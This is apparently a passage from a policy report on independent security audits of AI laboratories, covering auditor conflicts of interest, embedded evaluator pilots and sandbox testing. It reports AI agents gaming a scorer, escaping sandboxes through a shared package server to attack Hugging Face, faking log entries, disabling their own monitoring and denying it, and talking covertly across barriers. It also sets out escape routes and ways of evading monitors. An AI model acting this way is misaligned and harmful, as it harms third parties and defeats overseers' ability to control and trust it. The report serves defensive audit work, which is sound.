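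Financial auditing also limits how much an auditor can depend on one client. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm that earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years running has to consider extra safeguards, and after five years it normally has to give up the audit. This limit would be hard to apply to specialists in frontier AI. If an audit cost $3 million a year, which is within Brundage and colleagues' estimated range for the higher assurance levels, the auditor would need total fees of at least $20 million a year to stay within the limit. An auditor that worked only for frontier laboratories and charged them all the same would need at least seven clients.

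Large firms would pass this test easily, but they tend to have other business with the laboratories. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the consulting firm Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted a similar Accenture deal with OpenAI days earlier, so using a different laboratory's auditor list would not avoid the problem. Anthropic also has partnerships with Bain, described in *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026), and with Deloitte. The fee for a security audit may be a tiny part of such a firm's income, but a damaging report could hurt its much larger business selling the laboratory's models. A limit on audit fees therefore has to come with a limit on the firm's other business with the laboratory.

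Cooling-off periods are also difficult in a small field. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British systems assurance consultancy Adelard, says that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers. The article also reports METR's disclosures that it shares a research center with some laboratory staff and that some of its own staff have close personal relationships with AI company employees. A strict ban on such ties might leave nobody competent to do the audit. A more workable rule would bar former employees from drawing conclusions about systems they built, require them to sell their shares and have someone without ties review their work.

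Several evaluation organizations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard of "minimum operating conditions" published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Under the standard, evaluators disclose the conditions they worked under and their conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, published such a disclosure about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had agreed to five and reduced the scope of its evaluation, but it got only four. Readers of the disclosure can discount the result accordingly, but the disclosure did not give SecureBio the time it lacked.

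An auditor of a development environment could answer the same questions and also report who chose the samples and whether the laboratory knew in advance when the tests would happen.

### Testing "the audited company pays"

Suppose an auditor finds an open route from a sandbox to the internet a week before the laboratory plans to begin a large training run. Reporting the route may delay the run. The auditor's payment arrangement is good if nobody who wants to avoid the delay can punish the auditor for reporting the route.

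When the laboratory pays the auditor, its managers can hire a different one the next year. Companies nevertheless pay for SOC 2 examinations and most financial audits this way. Its advantages are that the money is available, the company that creates the risk bears the cost, and the auditor does not have to raise funds. American law reduces managers' influence over the financial audits of listed companies by making a board committee responsible for appointing and paying the auditor. A laboratory could go further by fixing the fee for several years and promising to explain any early termination publicly.

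Auditors who take no fee from a laboratory still depend on it for future access. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but NPR reports that METR acknowledges an incentive to stay on good terms with them because they provide access to unreleased models and free computing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Donors would also have to provide several million dollars a year for each laboratory audited at the higher assurance levels, and they may have interests of their own.

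Laboratories could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the auditor. If that body also set the terms of access, a laboratory could not dismiss an unwelcome auditor or deny it access. Someone would have to create the body, staff it with experts and make every laboratory contribute.

Insurers might pay for audits because they lose money when a client's security fails. But they would mostly care about losses that their policies cover. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked to exclude AI risks and that governments have not yet decided on those requests. Taxpayers could fund government auditors, who would then depend on political support.

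Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having laboratories pay their own auditors. They are right that the fee creates a conflict of interest, but an auditor who works for free still has one if the laboratory controls the terms of the work. Until something like a common fund exists, it seems tolerable for the laboratory to pay, provided that a board committee appoints the auditor for a fixed term and the auditor sells the laboratory nothing else.

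### The METR and Redwood pilot

In 2026 laboratories began to let outside evaluators work in their offices. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The two organisations also investigated the Hugging Face attack separately. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that they had six days of access to OpenAI's offices for that investigation.

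The researchers in the pilot could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that stayed on the premises. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. These details come from The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

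METR and Redwood found gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

This pilot came closer to a security audit than any other arrangement in 2026. Outsiders examined a real control inside a development environment and reported failures that were presumably unwelcome to OpenAI. But only two researchers took part, and they worked for three weeks, well short of the months that AAL-2 calls for. They assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before July 21, so their findings cannot show whether it worked in the months that followed. A board member should treat those findings as open until someone independent tests the fixes.

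### The November agreements and Accenture

On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four organizations.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens during internal use and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on related research before, which gives it useful knowledge but also means it will be examining a familiar partner.

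METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, subject to the agreed access. OpenAI also announced a preliminary agreement for METR to assess its monitoring again. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR's own proposal for an alignment assessment.

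Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Beginning in early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read many transcripts of earlier training and test runs. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

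Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the agreements, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "supplementation" for outside help that adds expertise instead of checking a developer's claims. Goodfire's work may be valuable, but it is mostly supplementation.

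Anthropic appointed Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in mid-September. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and that Anthropic pays for it directly. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. When NPR asked about Accenture's other business with Anthropic, Accenture pointed to the companies' press releases, which did not address the conflict of interest.

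A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that organizations in this role should not have other significant business with the laboratory, a condition Accenture would not meet.

| Arrangement | Main subject | Does it test a security control? |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Monitoring of AI agents | Yes, monitoring |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers | Partly, by asking whether OpenAI could detect it |
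| METR at OpenAI | Behavior during a large training run | Yes, if the planned monitoring assessment goes ahead |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | How Anthropic trains, builds and deploys models | Unclear |

Most of these projects study how models behave and whether the laboratory would notice bad behavior. This was already what outside assessment usually meant. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined it as evaluating models to check claims about their capabilities and safeguards. None of the four November assignments, as OpenAI described them, audits weight storage, account permissions or the network around a sandbox, so a laboratory could host all these evaluators and still not know whether a former employee's account can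 copy the weights.

### Making access safe

Laboratories have good reason to be careful about auditors, because an auditor with access to training code can take ideas to a rival, and an auditor's laptop gives attackers another target. Gomez and colleagues outline three protections that a laboratory can combine.

In tiered access, the sensitivity of the material determines who can see it. The whole audit team might read policies and organization charts, named members might read incident records and interview staff, and only a few might inspect source code and live logs. Hardly any auditors need to read the model weights, because they can check how the laboratory protects them by examining where the files are stored, who has permission to open them and when anyone last copied them.

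A clean room is a controlled environment where auditors can examine sensitive material but cannot take it away. They might work at the laboratory's office, on a device without an internet connection, and leave with notes that a security officer has checked. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the team into the room, under a stricter confidentiality agreement. OpenAI applied a similar principle with its on-site devices in the summer pilot.

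Access can also expire on a set date or allow only a limited number of queries. These limits reduce the damage from a stolen auditor account, but a badly chosen limit can prevent a proper audit. If a year's access log has five million entries and an auditor can read 10,000 a day, reading it all would take 500 days. It would be better to let the auditor run a program over the complete log inside the clean room and export only the counts and the suspicious entries.

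If an employee escorts the auditor everywhere, the laboratory knows which sandbox the auditor is about to test and could fix it first. The laboratory can reasonably record everything the auditor does, but the people who run the sandboxes should not learn which ones were chosen until the test is over.

Many researchers consider OpenAI's November terms too restrictive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and that they can ask to speak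 to more people.

Slack might matter more to a security audit than Von Arx's criticism suggests. An engineer who needs a blocked route opened for an afternoon may ask a colleague on Slack and never enter the exception in the official register. But Slack also contains private conversations and research unrelated to the audit. A fair compromise would let auditors search the channels used by infrastructure and security teams, while the laboratory keeps a record of their searches.

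Auditors with more access also need more time. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI-generated summaries of material too sensitive to share directly, but an auditor who relies on these summaries should check a sample against the originals.

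### Who decides what the public reads

Laboratories and evaluators have argued most openly about publication. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a Russian-language account of Reuters reporting, reports that laboratories fear evaluators will pass secrets to competitors. The laboratories have considered supervising evaluators on site and barring them from working for several rivals at once. Such a ban would protect secrets, but it would also make an evaluator more dependent on one client, which a revenue limit is meant to prevent.

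More than 200 researchers signed an open letter demanding independent assessments, broad access and protection from retaliation by AI companies. Such access is hard to get because companies often regard information about a model's risks as a trade secret.

The terms in 2026 gave laboratories different degrees of control:

- For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.
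- For METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.
- In the summer pilot, the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.
- Apollo has to consider OpenAI's requests to redact confidential information, but OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.
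- Transluce has editorial control subject to redactions, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Secret redactions are the most troubling, because a reader cannot tell whether a report is complete. The restriction on Transluce also matters a great deal for audits of development environments, because the riskiest model there may never become public. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so directors can act on them, but outsiders will have to trust the directors.

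Editing can change a report without deleting a finding. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack and removed nonpublic information, though the researchers maintained that their main conclusions remained. An auditor should let the laboratory correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but the auditor should make the final decision on the conclusions.

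Some secrecy is justified. If an auditor finds a way around a monitor, publishing it before the laboratory has fixed the problem would help attackers. The contract can allow a delay in publication up to a set deadline, limit redactions to agreed reasons and require the public report to mark each redaction. The board should receive the complete version.

### Staff who talk to auditors

Engineers know things an auditor cannot learn from logs, such as which alerts everyone ignores and which rule has a permanent exception, but they have to feel safe saying so.

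In early October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that OpenAI told him orally he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes Balesni, who said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He said he understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the three said they had become concerned about a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

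OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter had disclosed and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also promised to keep working with outside assessors. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, noted that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

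Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A laboratory has to be able to act against researchers who share secrets without permission, but if these researchers were doing their job, OpenAI punished the cooperation that an audit depends on. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who supports AI whistleblowers, sees the dismissals as proof of the dangers of self-policing. The dismissals don't prove retaliation, but an engineer who hears that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR, and doesn't know what the colleague said, has good reason to say as little as possible.

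OpenAI's November rules could add to that caution. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. Apollo also cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Requiring confirmation can keep rumors out of the published findings, and Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But under these terms, an employee who wants to report a manager has no confidential way to reach the assessors.

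A laboratory should therefore tell staff in writing, before the audit begins, what they can share with auditors and whom to ask when they are unsure. Staff should be able to approach the auditors in private about any matter within the audit's scope, but should discuss protected technical secrets only in the clean room. Before the laboratory disciplines an employee over a conversation with an auditor, a board committee should review the evidence and hear from both of them.

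## Testing the sandboxes where models are trained and evaluated

Auditors should test the sandboxes soon after they get access, because a flaw in a sandbox lets a model do damage outside the laboratory before anyone has decided to release it. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. The case is unusually well documented, because OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 and METR published an independent investigation with a Redwood researcher the same day.

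### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent and never intended to release it.

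Each agent worked in its own container without a direct internet connection. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. Many sandboxes shared this server and a login to it, and the server could reach the internet. Agents could therefore use it to get out of any connected sandbox and to leave messages for each other.

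An agent first wrote a file to the server on April 20. On May 8, during a training run, an agent whose task depended on files it couldn't open tried and failed to get online through the server. On May 12, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed some of the notes and the forbidden internet access, but agents were still misusing the server in June.

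On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning the next day, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared login and blocked the weak points they had found. Incident response leaders did not yet know how significant the messages were.

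OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store material related to their tasks. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and between July 11 and July 13 they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. They ran code on 41 production servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

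Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving the package server. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own cloud systems, where they read 956 secrets such as passwords and keys, including the monitoring tool's credentials. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20, the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced it on July 21.

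OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 of them used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Either way, they were trying to cheat on a test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

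METR concentrated its investigation on July 7 to July 13, excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems and did not check OpenAI's report. The account of the missed warnings in May and June and the figure of 956 secrets therefore come from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

### Which tests could have exposed the failures

| What failed | Control that should have held | Test that could have exposed it |
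|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes had no direct internet connection but could reach a server that did | No route to the internet, even through shared services | From a sandbox, try to contact the auditor's own outside server through every reachable service |
| Agents took over the package server and used it to get out | A separate barrier around the server | Give a tester full control of the server and see whether traffic can get out |
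| Agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages and files | Separate logins and storage for each run | Leave a harmless marker in one sandbox and search for it from others |
| Responders let the evaluation continue on June 27 | A written rule that a breached boundary stops the run | Stage a harmless breach and time how long the run continues |
| Agents were online again within a day of the July 7 restart | A full isolation test before any restart | Repeat every probe on the rebuilt system |
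| Agents moved into OpenAI's cloud and read 956 secrets | Narrow permissions for every machine and service | Give a tester one compromised machine and see which dummy secrets it can read |

Giving a tester control of the package server is probably the most useful of these tests because the tester doesn't need to know how an attacker would take it over. OpenAI could not have scanned for a flaw that nobody had discovered, but a short test that assumed the server had been taken over would have shown that the internet could be reached from it.

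The failures affected training as well as testing. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could reach the message board and the internet. Some agents solved their training tasks by exploiting the surrounding infrastructure and received a reward for it. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had increased over one training run. A leak in a training sandbox can therefore teach a model to look for other leaks, so auditors should treat training sandboxes as at least as important as those used for dangerous-capability tests.

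### Environments that were isolated in name only

In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated", although the agents had already escaped from it. The description was accurate if "isolated" meant having no direct internet connection. But the agents could install packages through an internal server, as the same statement mentioned, and they used this exception to escape.

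A similar mistake caused another escape at OpenAI on September 20. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes a research model that had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. The search tool returned nothing useful and the environment blocked direct connections to search engines, but OpenAI had misconfigured the domain-name service, which let the model send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had already spent two months strengthening its containment.

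Outside test providers have made this mistake too, as Irregular did when it accidentally left OpenAI's models connected to the internet.

Anthropic also had misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the evaluations dated back to April, although Anthropic disclosed the breaches only on July 30. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*.

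There are also reports of misbehaving AI at Google, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Smaller incidents seem common too. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that by October 23, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents.

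In several of these cases, people relied on the environment working as intended, and a model found a way in which it did not. An auditor should therefore not accept "isolated" as a description of a sandbox. The laboratory should list every connection the sandbox has and claim that there are no others, because the auditor can disprove that claim by finding a single unlisted connection.

### Mapping every way out

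The auditor starts with one sandbox and lists everything it can contact: package servers, web caches, domain-name services, storage, logging systems, the service that runs the model and the cloud provider's management interface. The auditor then checks what each of these can contact, and continues until every path ends at a block or at the internet. A list of direct connections would have missed the route through OpenAI's package server.

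The laboratory's network diagram shows what the engineers meant to build, so the auditor should compare it with the live configuration and records of actual traffic. If a service appears in the traffic but not in the diagram, the auditor has found an undocumented connection or an outdated diagram, and either one needs correcting.

Sandboxes can have different levels of internet access depending on the task. At OpenAI, some research tasks ran without internet access, while others could use a browser or a cache of web pages. Auditors should sample every configuration in use, because they would learn nothing about the others by testing only the strictest one.

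Some connections to outside networks will always remain. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's new training environment still has some because staff have to operate and monitor the experiments. Clubic quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that real isolation would require research teams to practically move into the data centers. A laboratory can reasonably decide against that, but each remaining connection needs an owner, a reason and a regular test.

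The map should include outside providers that run the laboratory's models. The laboratory should not send a provider a model until the provider's sandbox has passed the same probes as an internal one, preferably with the auditor watching. The contract should let the auditor return without notice and require the provider to save the network configuration it used for each test. Practice targets should use only addresses that the provider controls, so that a model that follows a link in the exercise does not reach someone else's website.

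If the provider refuses to let the auditor in, the laboratory can run the test in its own environment. A promise that the provider's environment has no internet access is not enough, since Irregular's clients presumably had such a promise.

### Trying to reach the internet from inside

For the basic test, the auditor sets up a server with nothing valuable on it outside the laboratory. A small program inside a sandbox then tries to contact that server through every connection on the map, using a different code word for each. If a code word arrives, the auditor knows which route is open. The program should send only the code word. The laboratory's security team should know that a test may happen, but not when or where.

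The auditor also has to confirm that a missing message was blocked by the sandbox. If the outside server is down, no messages will arrive and every sandbox will appear to pass. The auditor should therefore send the same message from a machine that is allowed to use the internet. If this message doesn't arrive either, the test is invalid.

Auditors should take results from the outside server and the network equipment, because records made inside the sandbox may be unreliable. METR found that agents had successfully faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors use. Even so, if the important records are out of the agent's reach, an auditor doesn't need to decide which records the agent could alter.

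A fixed program tests only the escape routes that someone has thought of. To look for others, the laboratory can tell capable agents to escape from an isolated copy of the environment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines from September in which OpenAI recommends using versions of the model saved during training, after checking that the test is safe. Using these versions makes the test more realistic than using last year's model, which may be much less capable than the one in the sandbox. OpenAI also recommends attacking every service the model could contact.

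The auditor should also include some impossible tasks and give the agents as much time as they would have in a real run. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to end up on the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. A sandbox test that consists of short, solvable tasks could therefore miss the behavior that led to the July attack.

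A test also needs enough attempts to detect rare escapes. Suppose 300 agents try to escape and all fail. If each had a 1% chance of success, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a laboratory may launch tens of thousands of agents. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents will escape (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86), but a 97% chance that a test with 300 agents will have no escapes. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. In July, agents shared what they had discovered, so one success could help hundreds of others.

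Few auditors can run tens of thousands of attempts after every change, but tests that start from an assumed break-in can cover rare events with fewer attempts. The auditor gives the tester control of a container, rather than waiting for an agent to take one over, and checks whether the next barrier holds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a requirement that a single compromised workload or supporting service should not be enough to open a path to the internet. The auditor can test this by giving the tester control of each service in turn.

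### Checking that tasks are separate

Agents that cannot reach the internet may still be able to reach each other. To test separation, the auditor leaves a harmless file with a unique name in one sandbox, then searches for it from another sandbox running at the same time. The auditor should also put markers in every shared service that accepts any kind of input. On OpenAI's rebuilt package server, agents communicated through folder names, so a test that checked only file contents would have missed their messages.

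The auditor should repeat the search after the sandbox has closed. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Deleting the containers had not removed the key material because it was stored on the shared server.

Tasks that are separated on the network can still communicate through shared hardware. Engadget reports that in OpenAI's later tests, agents communicated through a processor they shared. OpenAI added checks for attempted collaboration to its monitoring. A laboratory could avoid this problem by giving its riskiest runs their own machines, but doing the same for ordinary work would be expensive. The auditor should at least record which tasks share hardware and who approved the sharing.

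### Who can switch safeguards off

A laboratory sometimes has good reasons to remove a safeguard. OpenAI would have learned little about its models' abilities from ExploitGym if filters had blocked every attempt. But someone has to decide whether the sandbox can contain a model without those filters. The auditor should ask for a list of every safeguard that was off during each run, who approved its removal and when it was due to be turned back on. The auditor can then compare this list with the actual settings.

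Next, the auditor tries to switch off a network block or a monitor from an ordinary researcher's account, an infrastructure engineer's account and the account under which an agent works. Only the people on the approved list should succeed. The agent's account is especially important to test. Clubic reports that in early October one OpenAI agent disabled alerts to the security team during an internal coding task, while another removed its own monitoring module and then denied having done so. OpenAI concluded that the agents had taken ordinary coding instructions as permission. Clearer instructions might have helped, but if the agent's account cannot change the monitor, the monitor keeps running even when the agent misinterprets its instructions.

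A failed check should also stop the run. During the September 20 escape, a top-priority alert went out in less than 12 minutes, and a person started looking at it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the model continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In July, agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access across several clusters.

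To test the shutdown, the auditor stages a harmless breach in a real run that the laboratory is willing to lose. The auditor measures the time from when the test message leaves the sandbox to when the agent can no longer act, not to when someone presses a button, because the command may fail. The auditor should also disable the checking software and try to launch a new run. If the run starts, the laboratory may be operating without protection whenever that software crashes.

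A laboratory can save the state of a run before stopping it, so that a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to investigate. This matters because research teams may object that false alarms will destroy expensive work. The laboratory can also set a lower threshold for cutting off a sandbox's network than for ending the whole run. It should give whoever is on call a rule for making these decisions. On June 27, OpenAI's responders correctly identified what the agents were doing and still let them continue.

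### Testing again after every change

When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, it fixed the problems its responders had found. Before restarting the evaluations, it also needed evidence that no other route out of the sandbox was open. Agents found one within a day of the restart. An auditor who retested only the original flaw would have recorded the repair as successful.

Changes that look unrelated to security can also open a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI warns in its technical report that several harmless-looking changes made over days or weeks can create gaps. The laboratory should therefore run the basic probes automatically whenever someone changes a network rule, a shared service, a sandbox image or an agent's tools, and block the change if a probe escapes. The computing power these probes need is too small to justify skipping them.

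A long simulated attack by capable agents is more expensive and should be run before major events, such as starting a large training run, introducing a more capable model or restarting after an escape. According to Clubic, OpenAI now requires a simulated attack campaign before each frontier training run. The auditor should check that the environment did not change between the campaign and the start of training. If it did, at least the affected tests have to be repeated before the model runs.

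### OpenAI's pauses and its offline environment

OpenAI stopped some of its research twice in 2026 to repair its containment. After the July attack, it paused work in its research clusters that used frontier models and could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It reviewed this work case by case and let some of it resume under new controls, but completely shut down the research model behind the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, restarting it on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

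The September escape led to another pause, in which OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1. It also limited the domain-name service to approved addresses and types of request, added blocks at two independent layers and gave up training the model that had escaped.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 23) reports that frontier training and most evaluations now take place without access to the live internet. Agents can still use browsers and other tools, but they see an "offline world" of stored web pages. They can communicate only with agents they have permission to contact. Virtual machines separate the agents from the computers they run on, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

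Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. It chose the models with the strongest cyber abilities and gave them source code and details of the configuration, which an ordinary agent would have had to discover. Their goals included reaching an outside server and crossing internal boundaries. This was a demanding test, and the agents succeeded in several ways:

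- They found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services.
- They escaped from virtual machines, moved between systems and reached the live internet.
- They communicated across barriers that were supposed to separate them.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A laboratory that installs only released versions would still have had the flaw. OpenAI reported it to the developers, who have since released a fixed version.

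OpenAI says that it patched software, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before training resumed. It plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify more access, but Engadget notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be. An auditor should ask OpenAI to write down the conditions for restoring access now, while no one is waiting for a particular training run to be reconnected.

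By November, OpenAI no longer treated the sandbox as sufficient protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuous attacks by the company's strongest models, monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These are sensible responses to the July failures.

### How far to trust a laboratory's own test

OpenAI's reports of successful escapes are quite credible, because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own security. They also show that the tests were hard enough to find serious problems. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the fixes work and whether other escape routes remain, because OpenAI chose the targets, ran the attacks, decided which findings mattered and approved its own repairs.

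According to The Tribune, OpenAI says its agents found no way to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. Routes that are hard to exploit could still exist, as could easy ones that a monitor would detect. The easy ones are acceptable only if the monitor works and someone stops the agent in time.

There is some reason to doubt the monitor. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood discovered a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from it, The Straits Times reports. They have not verified OpenAI's fixes. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI has replayed the July attack against its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but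 OpenAI built the new system after studying that attack, so an attack its developers had never seen would be a better test.

Testing on a copy of the sandbox is the responsible choice when agents are trying to escape, but a copy may not include every mistake in the original. The September escape depended on a configuration error in a live environment. If the engineers had built the copy from a correct template, agents could have attacked it for weeks without finding that error.

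An outside auditor can make the campaign's results more trustworthy without repeating all of it. The auditor can compare the copy's configuration with the live one, retest a selection of the reported weaknesses after the repairs, and run harmless probes in live sandboxes that the laboratory did not select. The auditor should also see the complete list of attempts, including those that OpenAI stopped early or considered unimportant. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehavior systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. Auditors could also test against the real failures in that log, such as the May 8 incident in which an agent could not open a spreadsheet's linked files.

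## Checking that monitoring sees, alerts and gets a response

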